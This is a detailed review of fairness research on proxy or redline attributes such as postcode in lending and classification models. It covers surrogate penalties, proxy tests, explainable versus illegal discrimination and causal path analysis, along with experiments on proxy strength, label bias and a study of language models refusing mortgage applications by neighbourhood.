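Training can produce scores like those of the twenty applicants without anyone designing them. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers of varying complexity on 1,000 people from the US census income data, with a limit on the covariance. A tighter limit reduced the gap for the simpler models but made no difference for the most complex ones. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a complex model can meet the limit by changing a few people's scores by a large amount, which reduces accuracy only slightly and leaves almost all the decisions unchanged. They conclude that such limits are mainly useful for simple classifiers.

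Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, study the problem of extreme scores more generally. They collect earlier counterexamples, including one from Zafar and colleagues' own 2019 paper and one from Bendekgey and Sudderth, in which adding a single extreme point to an artificial dataset greatly shifts the model's decision boundary. In real data, using the usual box-plot rule for outliers, they found that extreme scores made up 7.6% of the census income data, 5.1% of the COMPAS criminal records and 0.8% of a bank's marketing records. Almost all of these scores were above the cut-off, which for the COMPAS records means a prediction of reoffending rather than a favourable result.

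To calculate the true gap, one counts each approved person as 1 and each refused person as 0. The covariance uses the raw score instead, so someone with a score of 9 counts nine times as much as someone with a score of 1. Yao and colleagues replace the raw score with an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 1:

1/(1 + e^(−w × score))

As w increases, the curve gets closer to a sudden step from 0 to 1. For the twenty applicants, the covariance indicates no difference between the groups. The curve gives a difference of −0.32 with w = 1 and −0.77 with w = 4, close to the true gap of −0.80. But w cannot be too large, because a very steep curve is nearly flat away from the step, and training again gets little guidance.

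Yao and colleagues compared the two approaches on three datasets, adding a penalty on either the covariance or the difference measured by the curve. These are the sizes of the gaps:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | No penalty | Penalty on covariance | Penalty using the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | Sex | 0.182 | 0.060 | 0.029 |
| Bank marketing | Age | 0.192 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
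| COMPAS | Race | 0.281 | 0.039 | 0.030 |

The curve did better each time, but its advantage exceeded the typical variation between runs only on the census data. The covariance penalty removed at least two-thirds of the gap in every dataset. Covariance can therefore be useful in practice even though it can fail completely in theory, at least for the linear classifiers in this experiment, the kind Lohaus and colleagues consider suitable for it.

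A penalty only discourages a gap, and a developer has to find the right strength by trial and error. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, combine a smooth approximation of the step with a strict limit that the trained model must satisfy. They tested this on census income data and law school records, requesting various minimum ratios between the two groups' selection rates. With an ordinary S-shaped curve, the models fell well short of the requested ratios. Multiplying the scores by 50 made the curve much steeper, and the models then matched the requests closely. Limits on the covariance could also raise the ratio, but it was hard to predict which limit would produce a given ratio.

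If the curve's value for every person is within γ of the correct 0 or 1, the measured difference is also guaranteed to be within 2γ of the true gap. Khatti and colleagues state a stricter bound of γ, but it fails when a model approves all of one group and none of the other. For example, if the curve gives 0.9 for everyone approved and 0.1 for everyone refused, γ is 0.1 and the measured difference is 0.8, but the true gap is 1. Covariance has no such guarantee because raw scores have no upper limit.

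### A cluster in the middle of the range

Averages can also hide a redline attribute's relationship with group membership. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to a group protected by national origin, and the attribute is the year in which each applicant's credit history began. The histories of 100 applicants began in the middle year of the range. Of these, 80 belong to the protected group, perhaps because many of its members arrived as refugees that year. The other applicants are spread evenly over the earlier and later years:

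| Credit history began | Protected group (P=1) | Others (P=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 60 | 390 | 450 |
| Middle year | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Later | 60 | 390 | 450 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Both groups have the same average year, so the year's correlation with group membership is zero. If a model refuses the 100 people in the middle and approves everyone else, the refused and approved applicants also have the same average year, so the year's correlation with refusal is zero too. Yet the model refuses 40% of the protected group and 2.5% of the others, a gap of −0.375.

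This model uses only the year, so the gap is entirely due to the redline attribute. The product rule still applies if A is redefined as a yes/no variable, with A=1 for the middle year. The selection rates are 0 in the middle year and 1 elsewhere, which gives (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.025) = −0.375. The correlation with the year as a number could not detect this dependence.

A score that rises steadily with the year can't single out the cluster in the middle, but a decision tree can do it with two splits. Training is more likely to produce those splits if the records show that these 100 people repaid less often, or that past loan officers tended to refuse them.

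Even a plain cut-off on the year produces a gap in approval rates, although the correlation between year and group is zero. If the lender refuses only applicants with earlier histories, it approves 70% of the protected group and 51% of the others, a gap of +0.19. If it moves the cut-off by one year to refuse the middle year as well, it approves 30% and 49%, which reverses the gap to −0.19.

### Searching for the most revealing values

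*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for attributes like this. Sharma works for Upstart, a US AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods.

The test divides an attribute's values into regions and calculates the protected group's share of the people in each. For a categorical attribute such as country of birth, each value can be its own region. For a numerical attribute, the simplest choice is to split people into equal-sized bins, such as tenths. The test statistic is the largest of these shares, and the test flags the attribute if it reaches a threshold T.

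A single threshold for every group would be uneven. If T were always 0.95, a group that makes up half the population would reach it in a region where its members were 19 times as likely to be as other people. A group that makes up 3% of the population would need a factor of about 614, and one that makes up 80% would need only 4.75. Sharma therefore fixes this factor, called the **Bayes factor** (B), and calculates the threshold from it:

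T = B × p/(1 − p + B × p)

With B = 19 and a group share p of 0.20, T is 3.8/4.6, or 0.826.

In the credit history example, the protected group's share of the cluster is 0.80 and the Bayes factor is 0.40/0.025 = 16. This is just below B = 19, so the attribute passes the test at that level, even though a model could use it to create a gap of 37.5 percentage points. At B = 3, which Sharma uses elsewhere in the paper, the threshold for the group's share is 0.43, and the test easily flags the attribute. Sharma leaves the choice of B to the organisation running the test.

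The largest share also depends on the size of the regions. It is always 1 if each region contains one person, and it equals the group's share of the population if one region contains everybody. A boundary can also split a cluster. If the 100 people were spread over two neighbouring years and the boundary between two bins of 100 people fell in the middle, the share in each bin would be only about 0.47. Overlapping bins avoid this, but they involve many more comparisons, so the test is more likely to flag something by chance. Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval to allow for this.

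To compare the test with average measures, Sharma generated artificial attributes for 10,000 people, 20% of them in the protected group. One attribute rose smoothly with the probability of membership. Another had a pocket of group members in one tenth of the population, just below the middle of the range. A third was a yes/no attribute that only 1% of people had. At the strongest setting, the results were as follows:

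| Attribute | Largest group share in any region | Pearson correlation | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Pocket | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Rare value | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

As Sharma strengthened the relationship for the pocket, the correlation never went above 0.02, while the largest group share rose from 0.30 to 0.91. This confirms on a larger scale what the credit history example shows. It is evidence against the ordinary correlation but not against every average measure, because Cramér's V, which extends phi to variables with more than two categories, rose from 0.11 to 0.61.

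About 92 of the 100 people with the rare value belong to the protected group, but the group has about 2,000 members. A model that refused everyone with the rare value and approved everyone else would therefore have a gap of only about 4.5 percentage points. The same policy applied to the pocket would create a gap of about 44 points. Sharma's statistic is nearly the same for both attributes, so it does not indicate how large a gap each could cause. The low correlation for the rare value fairly reflects how few people it affects, although those people would still be refused.

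Sharma also ran the test on US census income data. Of the 122 people in the data who were born in China, 97.5% were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, and the test flagged birth in China. Mutual information, another average measure, was higher for birth in the United States, although only 1% of people born there were in that group. It counts evidence that someone is not in the group as well as evidence that someone is, and far more people in the data were born in the United States than in China.

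### Adjusting a revealing attribute

Sharma adjusts a flagged attribute instead of deleting it, adding a correction to each person's value that is calculated from the model's other inputs. The corrections are trained to lower the largest group share while staying small. On the artificial data, all the adjusted attributes passed the test. When the original attribute was a strong predictor of the outcome, the adjusted version kept between 68% and 90% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost.

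However, the correction depends only on the other inputs, which the model still receives. A sufficiently flexible model could therefore work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. The adjustment hides group information from anyone who looks only at the attribute, but the information remains in the inputs as a whole. Sharma measured the attribute's group shares and the model's accuracy, not the gap in its decisions between groups, so the experiment does not show whether discrimination fell.

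Sharma acknowledges that the test covers only one attribute at a time, so it can miss attributes that reveal group membership only in combination. Sharma also warns that the test fails for postcodes, the classic redline attribute, if the lender has estimated applicants' race from their addresses.

Finally, the test never looks at the model. These three models see the same 1,000 credit histories:

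| Model | Protected applicants approved | Others approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the middle year, approves the rest | 60% | 97.5% | −0.375 |
| Approves half of all applicants by lottery | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Approves the middle year and half of the rest by lottery | 70% | 51% | +0.19 |

The largest group share is 0.80 for all three, because it depends only on who the applicants are.

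## Whether differences explained by other attributes count as discrimination

The gaps in the earlier examples are differences between everyone in the protected group and everyone else. Many researchers consider this comparison too broad. If surgeons earn more than kitchen hands and fewer women than men are surgeons, a difference in average pay is weak evidence of whether employers pay women less for the same work. These researchers would compare only people who are alike in explanatory attributes such as profession or education.

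Some argue for comparing everyone, without adjusting for explanatory attributes, because those attributes may themselves reflect unequal treatment. *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* (Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023) points out that social groups have unequal access to education, so adjusting for education hides that part of the disadvantage. Whether to adjust matters a great deal for redline attributes, because a lender can offer the postcode itself as the explanation.

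### Explainable and illegal discrimination

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, divide the gap into a part that an explanatory attribute accounts for and a remainder. Their longer paper, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013), calls the two parts explainable and illegal. One of their examples is an invented university with two programmes:

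| | Women (P=1) | Men (P=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted for medicine | 120 of 800 (15%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Accepted for computer science | 70 of 200 (35%) | 360 of 800 (45%) |
| Accepted overall | 190 of 1,000 (19%) | 410 of 1,000 (41%) |

The gap is −0.22. Some of it would exist even without any bias, because most women apply to medicine, which accepts fewer people. To find out how much, Žliobaitė and colleagues average the women's and men's rates in each programme, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates, the university would accept 24% of women and 36% of men. So −0.12 of the gap is explainable, and the other −0.10 is illegal. In general,

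explainable gap = Σ (share of protected group with value i − share of others with value i) × average rate for value i

With two programmes, this is the product rule: (0.20 − 0.40) × (0.80 − 0.20) = −0.12. Those who expect a stronger correlation to mean more discrimination count this product as discrimination transmitted by a redline attribute, while Žliobaitė and colleagues subtract it as legitimate. The arithmetic is the same for a degree programme and a postcode, so the disagreement is only about whether the attribute is an acceptable reason for the decision.

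They argue that ignoring the explanations for a difference leads to reverse discrimination. As long as medicine is harder to get into and attracts more women, the university can equalise men's and women's overall admission rates only by favouring women in at least one programme. Similarly, women in the US census income data worked 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4, so equalising their incomes would mean paying men less than women for the same hours.

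Žliobaitė and colleagues also simulated 10,000 women and 10,000 men while varying the correlation between sex and programme. In one version, medicine was stricter but nobody discriminated. The gap between men and women grew with the correlation, and the choice of programme explained all of it. In another version, both programmes were equally strict but the decisions favoured men. A decision tree trained without sex then used the programme as a stand-in for it, and its illegal discrimination was strong when the two were strongly related and zero when they were unrelated. A stronger correlation can therefore widen a gap that is entirely legitimate or one that is entirely illegal, depending on how the original decisions were made.

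### Gaps that cancel when groups are combined

Adjusting for an attribute can also reveal gaps that the overall figures hide. Liu and colleagues give an invented example of 125 employees in two sectors, where the favourable outcome is a high income:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sector | 9 of 29 (31%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | +0.22 |
| Second sector | 1 of 21 (5%) | 12 of 42 (29%) | −0.24 |
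| Both sectors | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) | 0 |

Women do much better than men in one sector and much worse in the other, but equally well overall. Liu and colleagues' adjusted score would not show this either, because it averages the gaps within sectors, weighted by the number of people in each, which gives about −0.01.

Their Lemma 3 shows that, in general, a small overall gap does not guarantee small gaps within subgroups, or vice versa. The employment table is an example of the first case. For the second, suppose the university accepts 20% of each group's applicants to medicine and 40% of each group's applicants to computer science. The gap is then zero in each programme but −0.12 overall.

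Liu and colleagues attribute both cases to Simpson's paradox. Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues use that name only for an overall association that disappears within subgroups, as in the university example. They call the opposite case, as in the employment table, **Yule's effect**. They warn that developers can cause it by correcting a model only on average.

To demonstrate this, they trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. They compared the share of high earners it recognised in each racial group with the share it recognised in the whole population. Giving each group its own cut-off brought the national figures closer together, but the effects varied by state. In Connecticut, for example, the correction turned an advantage for Asian people into a disadvantage.

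The average size of the differences fell from 0.258 to 0.119 with the national correction, and to 0.105 when the researchers corrected five clusters of states separately, so the national correction achieved most of the improvement. Some groups within states are probably small enough for chance to explain part of the change, but the example still shows that the average can improve while treatment in some places gets worse.

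Lemma 3 does not establish which level is right. The best-known real case is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. Within departments there was a small bias in favour of women, but women tended to apply to the more competitive departments. Žliobaitė and colleagues conclude that there was no discrimination. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) is more cautious, noting that no earlier work had definitively settled whether admissions were fair if unrecorded factors also played a part.

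### Models that use only explanatory attributes

Liu and colleagues next apply the adjusted score to models in two lemmas. Lemma 4 concerns decision trees that split people only by explanatory attributes. Everyone who reaches the same end point of such a tree gets the same prediction, so the gap at each end point is zero, and so is the average gap. Lemma 5 extends this to any model whose inputs are all explanatory. People who are alike on those attributes get the same prediction, so the model is "non-discriminatory".

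Both results follow directly from the definition of the score. This has a striking consequence if a lender persuades a regulator that the area where an applicant lives is an explanatory attribute. Here are four lenders that decide by area alone, starting with classifier X:

| Approved: redlined area, elsewhere | Living in redlined area: protected group, others | Phi of area and approval | Overall gap | Gap adjusted for area |
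|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 70% | 60%, 40% | −0.40 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0%, 100% | 60%, 40% | −1 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0%, 100% | 80%, 20% | −1 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 0%, 100% | 100%, 0% | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The adjusted gap stays at zero even as the correlations of area with approval and with group rise to their maximum. The last lender refuses every protected applicant and approves everyone else. Neither area contains both groups, so we cannot compare the groups within an area, and Liu and colleagues define the gap as zero in such cases.

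Žliobaitė and colleagues have a stricter test, which requires a model to treat both groups alike within each area and to approve each area's residents at the average rate calculated from the records. The biased loan officers approved 40% of protected applicants and 80% of the others wherever they lived. The average of those two rates is 60% in both areas, so area explains none of the gap. The model trained on these officers' decisions using only area had a gap of −0.016 in the first city and −0.144 in the more segregated one. Its score under Lemma 5 is zero in both cities, but Žliobaitė and colleagues would count both gaps as entirely illegal. By their measure, the stronger correlation between area and group did lead to more discrimination, even with area accepted as explanatory.

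However, their method assumes that past decision makers discriminated directly, by group, and did not redline. If the officers had refused everyone in an area because of who lived there, both groups would have low approval rates there, and so would the area as a whole. The method would then treat the old redlining as an explanation.

### Who chooses the explanatory attributes

Liu and colleagues define redline and explanatory attributes as separate categories. Reclassifying a postcode from redline to explanatory can eliminate the measured discrimination without changing any decisions. The categories are flexible even in their own work, where they treat sex as a protected attribute in three of their four datasets but list it as explanatory in the German credit data.

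They also found that the average score fell as they adjusted for more attributes. They consider this reasonable because the added attributes justify more of the difference. But each added attribute also divides people into smaller groups, where the gaps become erratic. The largest gap in the German credit data, 1.0, came from a group of five people.

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) objects that adjusting for explanatory attributes gives decision makers a tool to "game the system". The objection is serious for redlining, since a lender has an incentive to propose the attribute that transmits the gap as the explanation for it. The objection is weaker when someone else chooses the attribute. Žliobaitė and colleagues accept that there is no "objective truth" about which attributes explain a difference, and they leave the decision to the law or to experts in the field. *Compatibility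 of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) reports a proposal that courts should choose in each case.

The choice of explanatory attribute can change the result a great deal. Žliobaitė and colleagues tried each attribute in the census income data as the explanation for the gap between men and women. Race explained none of it. Family relationship explained a lot, but its values include "husband" and "wife", so it largely restates a person's sex. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) also rejects relationship as an explanation, arguing that nobody's salary should depend on it, but accepts that working hours could be one. Most people would probably agree about those two. A postcode is harder to classify because it indicates both race and local property prices, which matter for a loan, as Žliobaitė and colleagues note.

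### Justified and unjustified paths

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, try to separate such influences by drawing a graph with arrows from causes to effects. In their loan example, race can affect the decision directly, or indirectly through postcode or income. They treat the income path as justified, because a bank may reasonably refuse people who earn too little, and the postcode path as unjustified. They define a redlining attribute as one that a decision maker cannot objectively justify using.

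They measure each path by imagining a change along that path alone. For postcode, they calculate how many more protected applicants would get a loan if their postcodes were distributed like the other group's and everything else stayed the same. Classifier X would approve 54% of them instead of 46%. This effect of 0.08 is the same size as the classifier's overall gap.

This method has an advantage when other inputs offset the postcode. Classifier Z had a gap of +0.04 because income outweighed the effect of area. Suppose that group membership affects area and income separately, and that only differences due to income are justified. The path through area still puts the protected group at a disadvantage of 12.7 percentage points, which Zhang and colleagues would count as discrimination. If the approval rates stay the same, this disadvantage rises steadily with segregation, starting from zero.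 For this measure and this classifier, a stronger correlation between area and group therefore does mean more discrimination.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to US census income data, with marital status as the redlining attribute. The effect of sex on income was 0.175 through marital status and only 0.025 directly. On Dutch census data, where the outcome was occupation, the effect was 0.001 through marital status and 0.220 directly. Žliobaitė and colleagues had instead treated marital status as an explanatory attribute, and found that it accounted for much of the income gap between men and women in the US data. Whether a difference associated with marital status counts as discrimination therefore depends on which role the attribute is given.

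The method cannot make that judgement. *CausalPre* (2025) describes a causal criterion with the same limitation as Lemma 5. Under this criterion, any reasonable classifier trained on the data counts as fair if every causal path from the protected attribute to the recorded outcome passes through an "admissible" attribute. A lender that gets postcode classed as admissible can again pass the test, provided every other path also passes through an admissible attribute.

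The method also depends on a correct graph. Zhang and colleagues draw an arrow from race to postcode, so they count the effect of postcode as part of the effect of race. Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues treat a person's state of residence as correlated with race but not caused by it, and they adjust for it. Treating the area in classifier X the first way gives an effect of 0.08, and treating it the second way gives none. Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell which kind a variable is, and that experts may disagree about the graph.

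Even the right graph may not be enough to separate justified from unjustified effects. Suppose race affects education, which affects the loan decision both directly and through postcode, and only the path through postcode is unjustified. Zhang and colleagues explain that one cannot tell from records alone how much of the effect follows each path, so they remove the influence of the unjustified paths without measuring it. *PopResume* (2026), which tests AI systems that screen résumés, has a related problem in separating job qualifications from demographic proxies. Either may influence the other, so the result depends on which one the calculation changes first. *PopResume* therefore averages the results from both orders.

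Software can infer a graph from data, as Zhang and colleagues did for the census records, but different procedures can give different graphs. *Causal Humility* (2026) compares several procedures on the same census income data. One of them left most of the relevant relationships unresolved, and the paper concludes that no single inferred graph can justify a firm claim about whether a discriminatory path exists.

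## What experiments show about proxy strength and group gaps

Even if a stronger correlation does not always mean more discrimination, it may still do so in most real data. Testing this requires several datasets whose inputs reveal group membership to different degrees, and a measure of how differently a model treats the groups in each.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, come closest to such a test. They used five datasets of records and two of medical images. They used the US census income data twice, once with sex as the protected attribute and once with marital status, for a total of eight pairs of dataset and attribute. They trained logistic regression, random forests and support vector machines on the records and neural networks on the images, never including the protected attribute as an input.

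The experiments measured **proxy strength** by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the same inputs. The model's score is the chance that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect identification scores 1. The score reflects how well the inputs predict the attribute in combination, as well as singly.

They also introduced **label bias**, meaning errors in recorded outcomes that disadvantage one group. They changed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones in the training data. They left the test data unaltered so they could compare the predictions with the original records.

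### Eight comparisons

Ceccon and colleagues' main measure is the difference between the groups' true positive rates, that is, the shares of people with favourable outcomes whom the model approves. For the medical images, they count a detected disease as favourable because it leads to treatment. These are the averages over ten runs, using logistic regression for the records:

| Data and protected attribute | Proxy strength | Difference, original labels | Difference, 20% changed | Difference, all changed |
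|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Census income, marital status | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Communities and crime, ethnicity | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Census income, sex | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
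| Census employment, ethnicity | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

With the original labels, the dataset with the strongest proxies had the smallest difference between groups. Chest X-rays reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly, yet the model found disease about equally often in the men and women who had it. The COMPAS records reveal race poorly, but the difference between racial groups was 0.17.

A rank correlation summarises the whole column by comparing how two lists order the datasets. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. The rank correlation between proxy strength and the difference in true positive rates is 0.17 with the original labels and 0.83 when all the disadvantaged group's favourable labels are changed. Using the random forests or support vector machines for the records instead gives 0.17 and 0.81.

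Ceccon and colleagues do not report these correlations, which were calculated from their published averages, and eight data points are very few. Without the chest X-rays, the first correlation rises from 0.17 to 0.75. The second is harder to attribute to chance, since random orderings of eight items would produce a correlation that strong only about 2% of the time. But the datasets differ in many ways besides proxy strength, and two of the eight points come from the same census records.

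### Why strong proxies matter more when labels are biased

Each group's true positive rate suggests a reason for the change. When Ceccon and colleagues changed every favourable label for women in the census income data to unfavourable, the model's true positive rate fell from 53% to 5% for women, but only from 61% to 60% for men. The other inputs identify women well enough for the model to learn that people like them do not have high incomes, without learning the same about men.

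In the COMPAS data, the share of Black defendants predicted not to reoffend (the favourable prediction) fell from 68% to 7%, and the share of white defendants fell from 85% to 22%. The proxies for race were weak, so the model could not separate the groups well and applied what it had learned from the false labels to both. The difference between the groups stayed small, but both were harmed and the model became nearly useless.

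This is how the loan officers' bias reached the model's decisions, but only to the extent that an applicant's area revealed their group. In *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, Tenev (2024) found the same mechanism by adding simulated ethnic bias to real decisions on mortgage applications. A model trained on the altered decisions reproduced the bias without using ethnicity.

### The gap in selection rates

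The pattern is weaker for the prediction gap, which Ceccon and colleagues give for the same models in an appendix. The table shows the sizes of the gaps, next to the gap in the original records:

| Data and protected attribute | Data gap | Prediction gap, original labels | Prediction gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Census income, marital status | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
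| Communities and crime, ethnicity | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Census income, sex | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| German credit, age | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Census employment, ethnicity | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The rank correlation between proxy strength and the prediction gap is 0.14 with the original labels and 0.40 with all of them changed. With the original labels, the data gap correlates much more strongly with the prediction gap, at 0.85. This also helps explain the chest X-ray results. Men and women in those data have disease at almost the same rate, so the model had almost no difference in outcomes to reproduce, however well the images revealed sex.

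Without the chest X-rays, the correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.72, so stronger proxies tend to go with larger gaps in the other seven cases. But the three cases with the strongest proxies also have the three largest data gaps, so comparing datasets cannot separate the influence of proxy strength from that of the data gap.

Label bias affects the two measures differently because the true positive rate covers only people with favourable outcomes. Only about 7% of unmarried people in the census data have high incomes. If a model misclassifies more of them, the group's true positive rate drops sharply, but its selection rate has little room to fall. In the COMPAS data, the prediction gap halved as the model gave fewer favourable predictions in every group. The support vector machine trained on the most biased labels gave nobody the favourable prediction, so its gap was zero.

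### Models trained on data with almost no gap

In 2018, Liu and colleagues tested how closely the group gap in a model's predictions follows the gap in its training data. They used four datasets: US census records, Canadian census records, German credit applications and COMPAS records. On each dataset, they trained a decision tree, a Bayesian network, a neural network, logistic regression and a support vector machine.

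In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the models on the original data. The support vector machine for German credit had a gap of zero, but only because it approved every applicant. Since 30% of the applications in the records had failed, its error rate was 30%. The researchers rightly warn against judging a model's discrimination without looking at its errors.

The analysis of the US census data also compared men and women within subgroups that shared attributes such as occupation and education. In the original records, every subgroup had a gap above the limit of 0.05, and the average gap was 0.17. In the models' predictions, the subgroups above the limit contained about a third of the people, but their average gap was between 0.46 and 0.49. The overall score barely changed, so it did not show how much the models had concentrated the differences.

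For the second experiment, they first used Calders and Verwer's method to produce outcomes with a smaller gap between men and women, and then trained the five models on those outcomes:

| Dataset | Gap in the adjusted training data | Gaps of the five models | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census | 0.007 | 0.092 to 0.248 | 7% to 11% |
| Canadian census | 0.034 | 0.028 to 0.045 | 4% |
| German credit | 0.141 | 0 to 0.054 | 7% to 21% |
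| COMPAS | 0.097 | 0.095 to 0.109 | 6% to 9% |

Liu and colleagues take these results as further evidence that a model's gap is independent of the gap in its training data. That interpretation fits the first and third rows better than the other two, where the gaps hardly changed. Both patterns are consistent with the error bound.

The return of the gap in the US census data may even be a case where weak proxies leave a larger gap. Calders and Verwer's method uses sex to bring the two groups' outcomes together. Liu and colleagues hold that a model must not use a protected attribute. If the second set of models followed that rule, they could imitate the adjustment only as far as they could infer sex from the other inputs. Stronger proxies would then have brought the models closer to equal rates.

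However, the experiments have serious limits as a test of redline attributes. Liu and colleagues did not vary or measure the strength of a redline attribute. They reduced every attribute to two values, splitting numbers at the median and sorting categories into the most common one and all the rest. A postcode attribute, for example, would record only whether someone lived in the most common postcode. They also tested each model on the people they had trained it on, which can make a model look more accurate than it would be with new applicants.

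### Removing features one at a time

Removing inputs from a single dataset varies proxy strength without comparing datasets that also differ in other ways. Ceccon and colleagues did this with census data on income and employment, using sex and ethnicity as the protected attributes. They removed the feature most correlated with the protected attribute, retrained the models, and repeated this until the remaining features predicted group membership no better than chance. At each stage, they measured how quickly the difference in true positive rates between groups grew as they changed more labels.

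In both datasets, it grew more slowly as the proxies became weaker. The effect was larger in the income data, where proxy strength started at 0.93, compared with 0.68 in the other dataset. This is the best experimental evidence for the expectation, at least when the labels are biased. But the test is not clean, because deleting a feature removes information about the outcome as well as about group. A model with few inputs may treat the groups alike simply because it can no longer distinguish between individuals.

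When Ceccon and colleagues removed only the feature most correlated with marital status from the income data, the gaps in selection rate and true positive rate both fell sharply. The same step made almost no difference in the employment data, where the proxies for ethnicity were already weak.

Adding a feature would be a cleaner test than deleting one. Ceccon and colleagues kept the original inputs and added artificial features whose correlation with the protected attribute ranged from 0 to 1. But they used these to check that their measure of proxy strength worked, and did not report how the features affected the group gaps.

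### Removing race and its closest correlates

Lenders usually have many more inputs than these datasets contain, so deleting a few may achieve less. Gillis and Spiess (2019) examined this in *Big Data and Discrimination*, using Boston-area mortgage applications from 1990. They simulated defaults because the records show lenders' decisions but not who later defaulted. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 2,000 clients with about 50 variables each, and used it to predict default for 2,000 new clients.

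Researchers compared three versions of a model that predicts default: one with race, one without it, and one without race or the ten variables most correlated with it. Removing race barely changed the differences in predicted default rates between white, Black and Hispanic clients. Removing the ten other variables as well made the differences smaller but did not eliminate them. Stanford Graduate School of Business, in an account of the research, describes the reduction as slight and lists education level and property type among the ten variables.

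The first result partly reflects the simulation's design. Race has no direct effect on default in the simulation, so a model that has the other variables gains little from knowing race. The second result is more informative. The effect is in the expected direction, but the result also shows why deleting the most correlated inputs can achieve less than hoped. About 40 variables remained, and together they could still reconstruct much of what the deleted ones had contributed. Gillis and Spiess stress that their figures illustrate a method and do not describe real lending. They also compare predicted risks, so the experiment does not show how many more clients in each group would get a loan.

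For the same reason, removing a feature often reduces accuracy only slightly. Sharma removed education from a model of Californians' incomes because the lowest education levels revealed membership of one racial group, and the model's ranking score fell only from 0.896 to 0.887.

*Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) reports a similar result for income groups, using real repayment records from unsecured US consumer loans between 2007 and 2018. It compares the share of actual defaulters that a model identifies among borrowers with high, middle and low incomes. Deleting income from the model's inputs did not equalise this share. The paper attributes much of the remaining difference to the interest rate, which reflects the lender's earlier judgement of the borrower, and a further 2.56 percentage points to loan size and home ownership. The data did not include race or sex, so the result may not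 carry over to them.

Withholding information about group can also harm one protected group while helping another. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform whose model excluded race and gender. They estimated each borrower's likely group and compared returns, reasoning that loans to every group should be about equally profitable if the lender priced risk correctly. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. On this measure, the lender charged women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little.

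The lender did not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on its variables. The model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, though US law would not allow a lender to use them. Inputs that revealed gender more fully would have corrected more of the error about women, so a stronger proxy for gender could have reduced discrimination as Coots and colleagues define it. A stronger proxy for race could have raised prices for Black borrowers.

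### The same neighbourhoods in four models

The gap also depends on how much a model uses an attribute, which can differ widely between models that see the same data. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. The models assessed each application twice, once as recorded and once with the area's figures replaced by those of a mostly white area with similar income in the same metropolitan region. The applicant's finances stayed the same, and the models never saw the applicant's race.

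The researchers made 15 comparisons for each model, covering three groups in five states:

| Model | Comparisons with significantly more refusals in the minority area | An example: refused in the minority area, in the white area |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 15 | 54.7%, 34.0% (Hispanic areas, New York) |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 13 of 15 | 50.4%, 37.3% (Hispanic areas, New York) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 of 15 | 68.7%, 62.5% (Black areas, New York) |
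| Mistral-7B | 2 of 15 | 49.8%, 47.5% (Black areas, Illinois) |

All four models were given the same areas, so the correlation between area and group can't explain why the models differ. The models are small and far less capable than the strongest ones now available, so the sizes of their gaps are weak evidence about newer systems.

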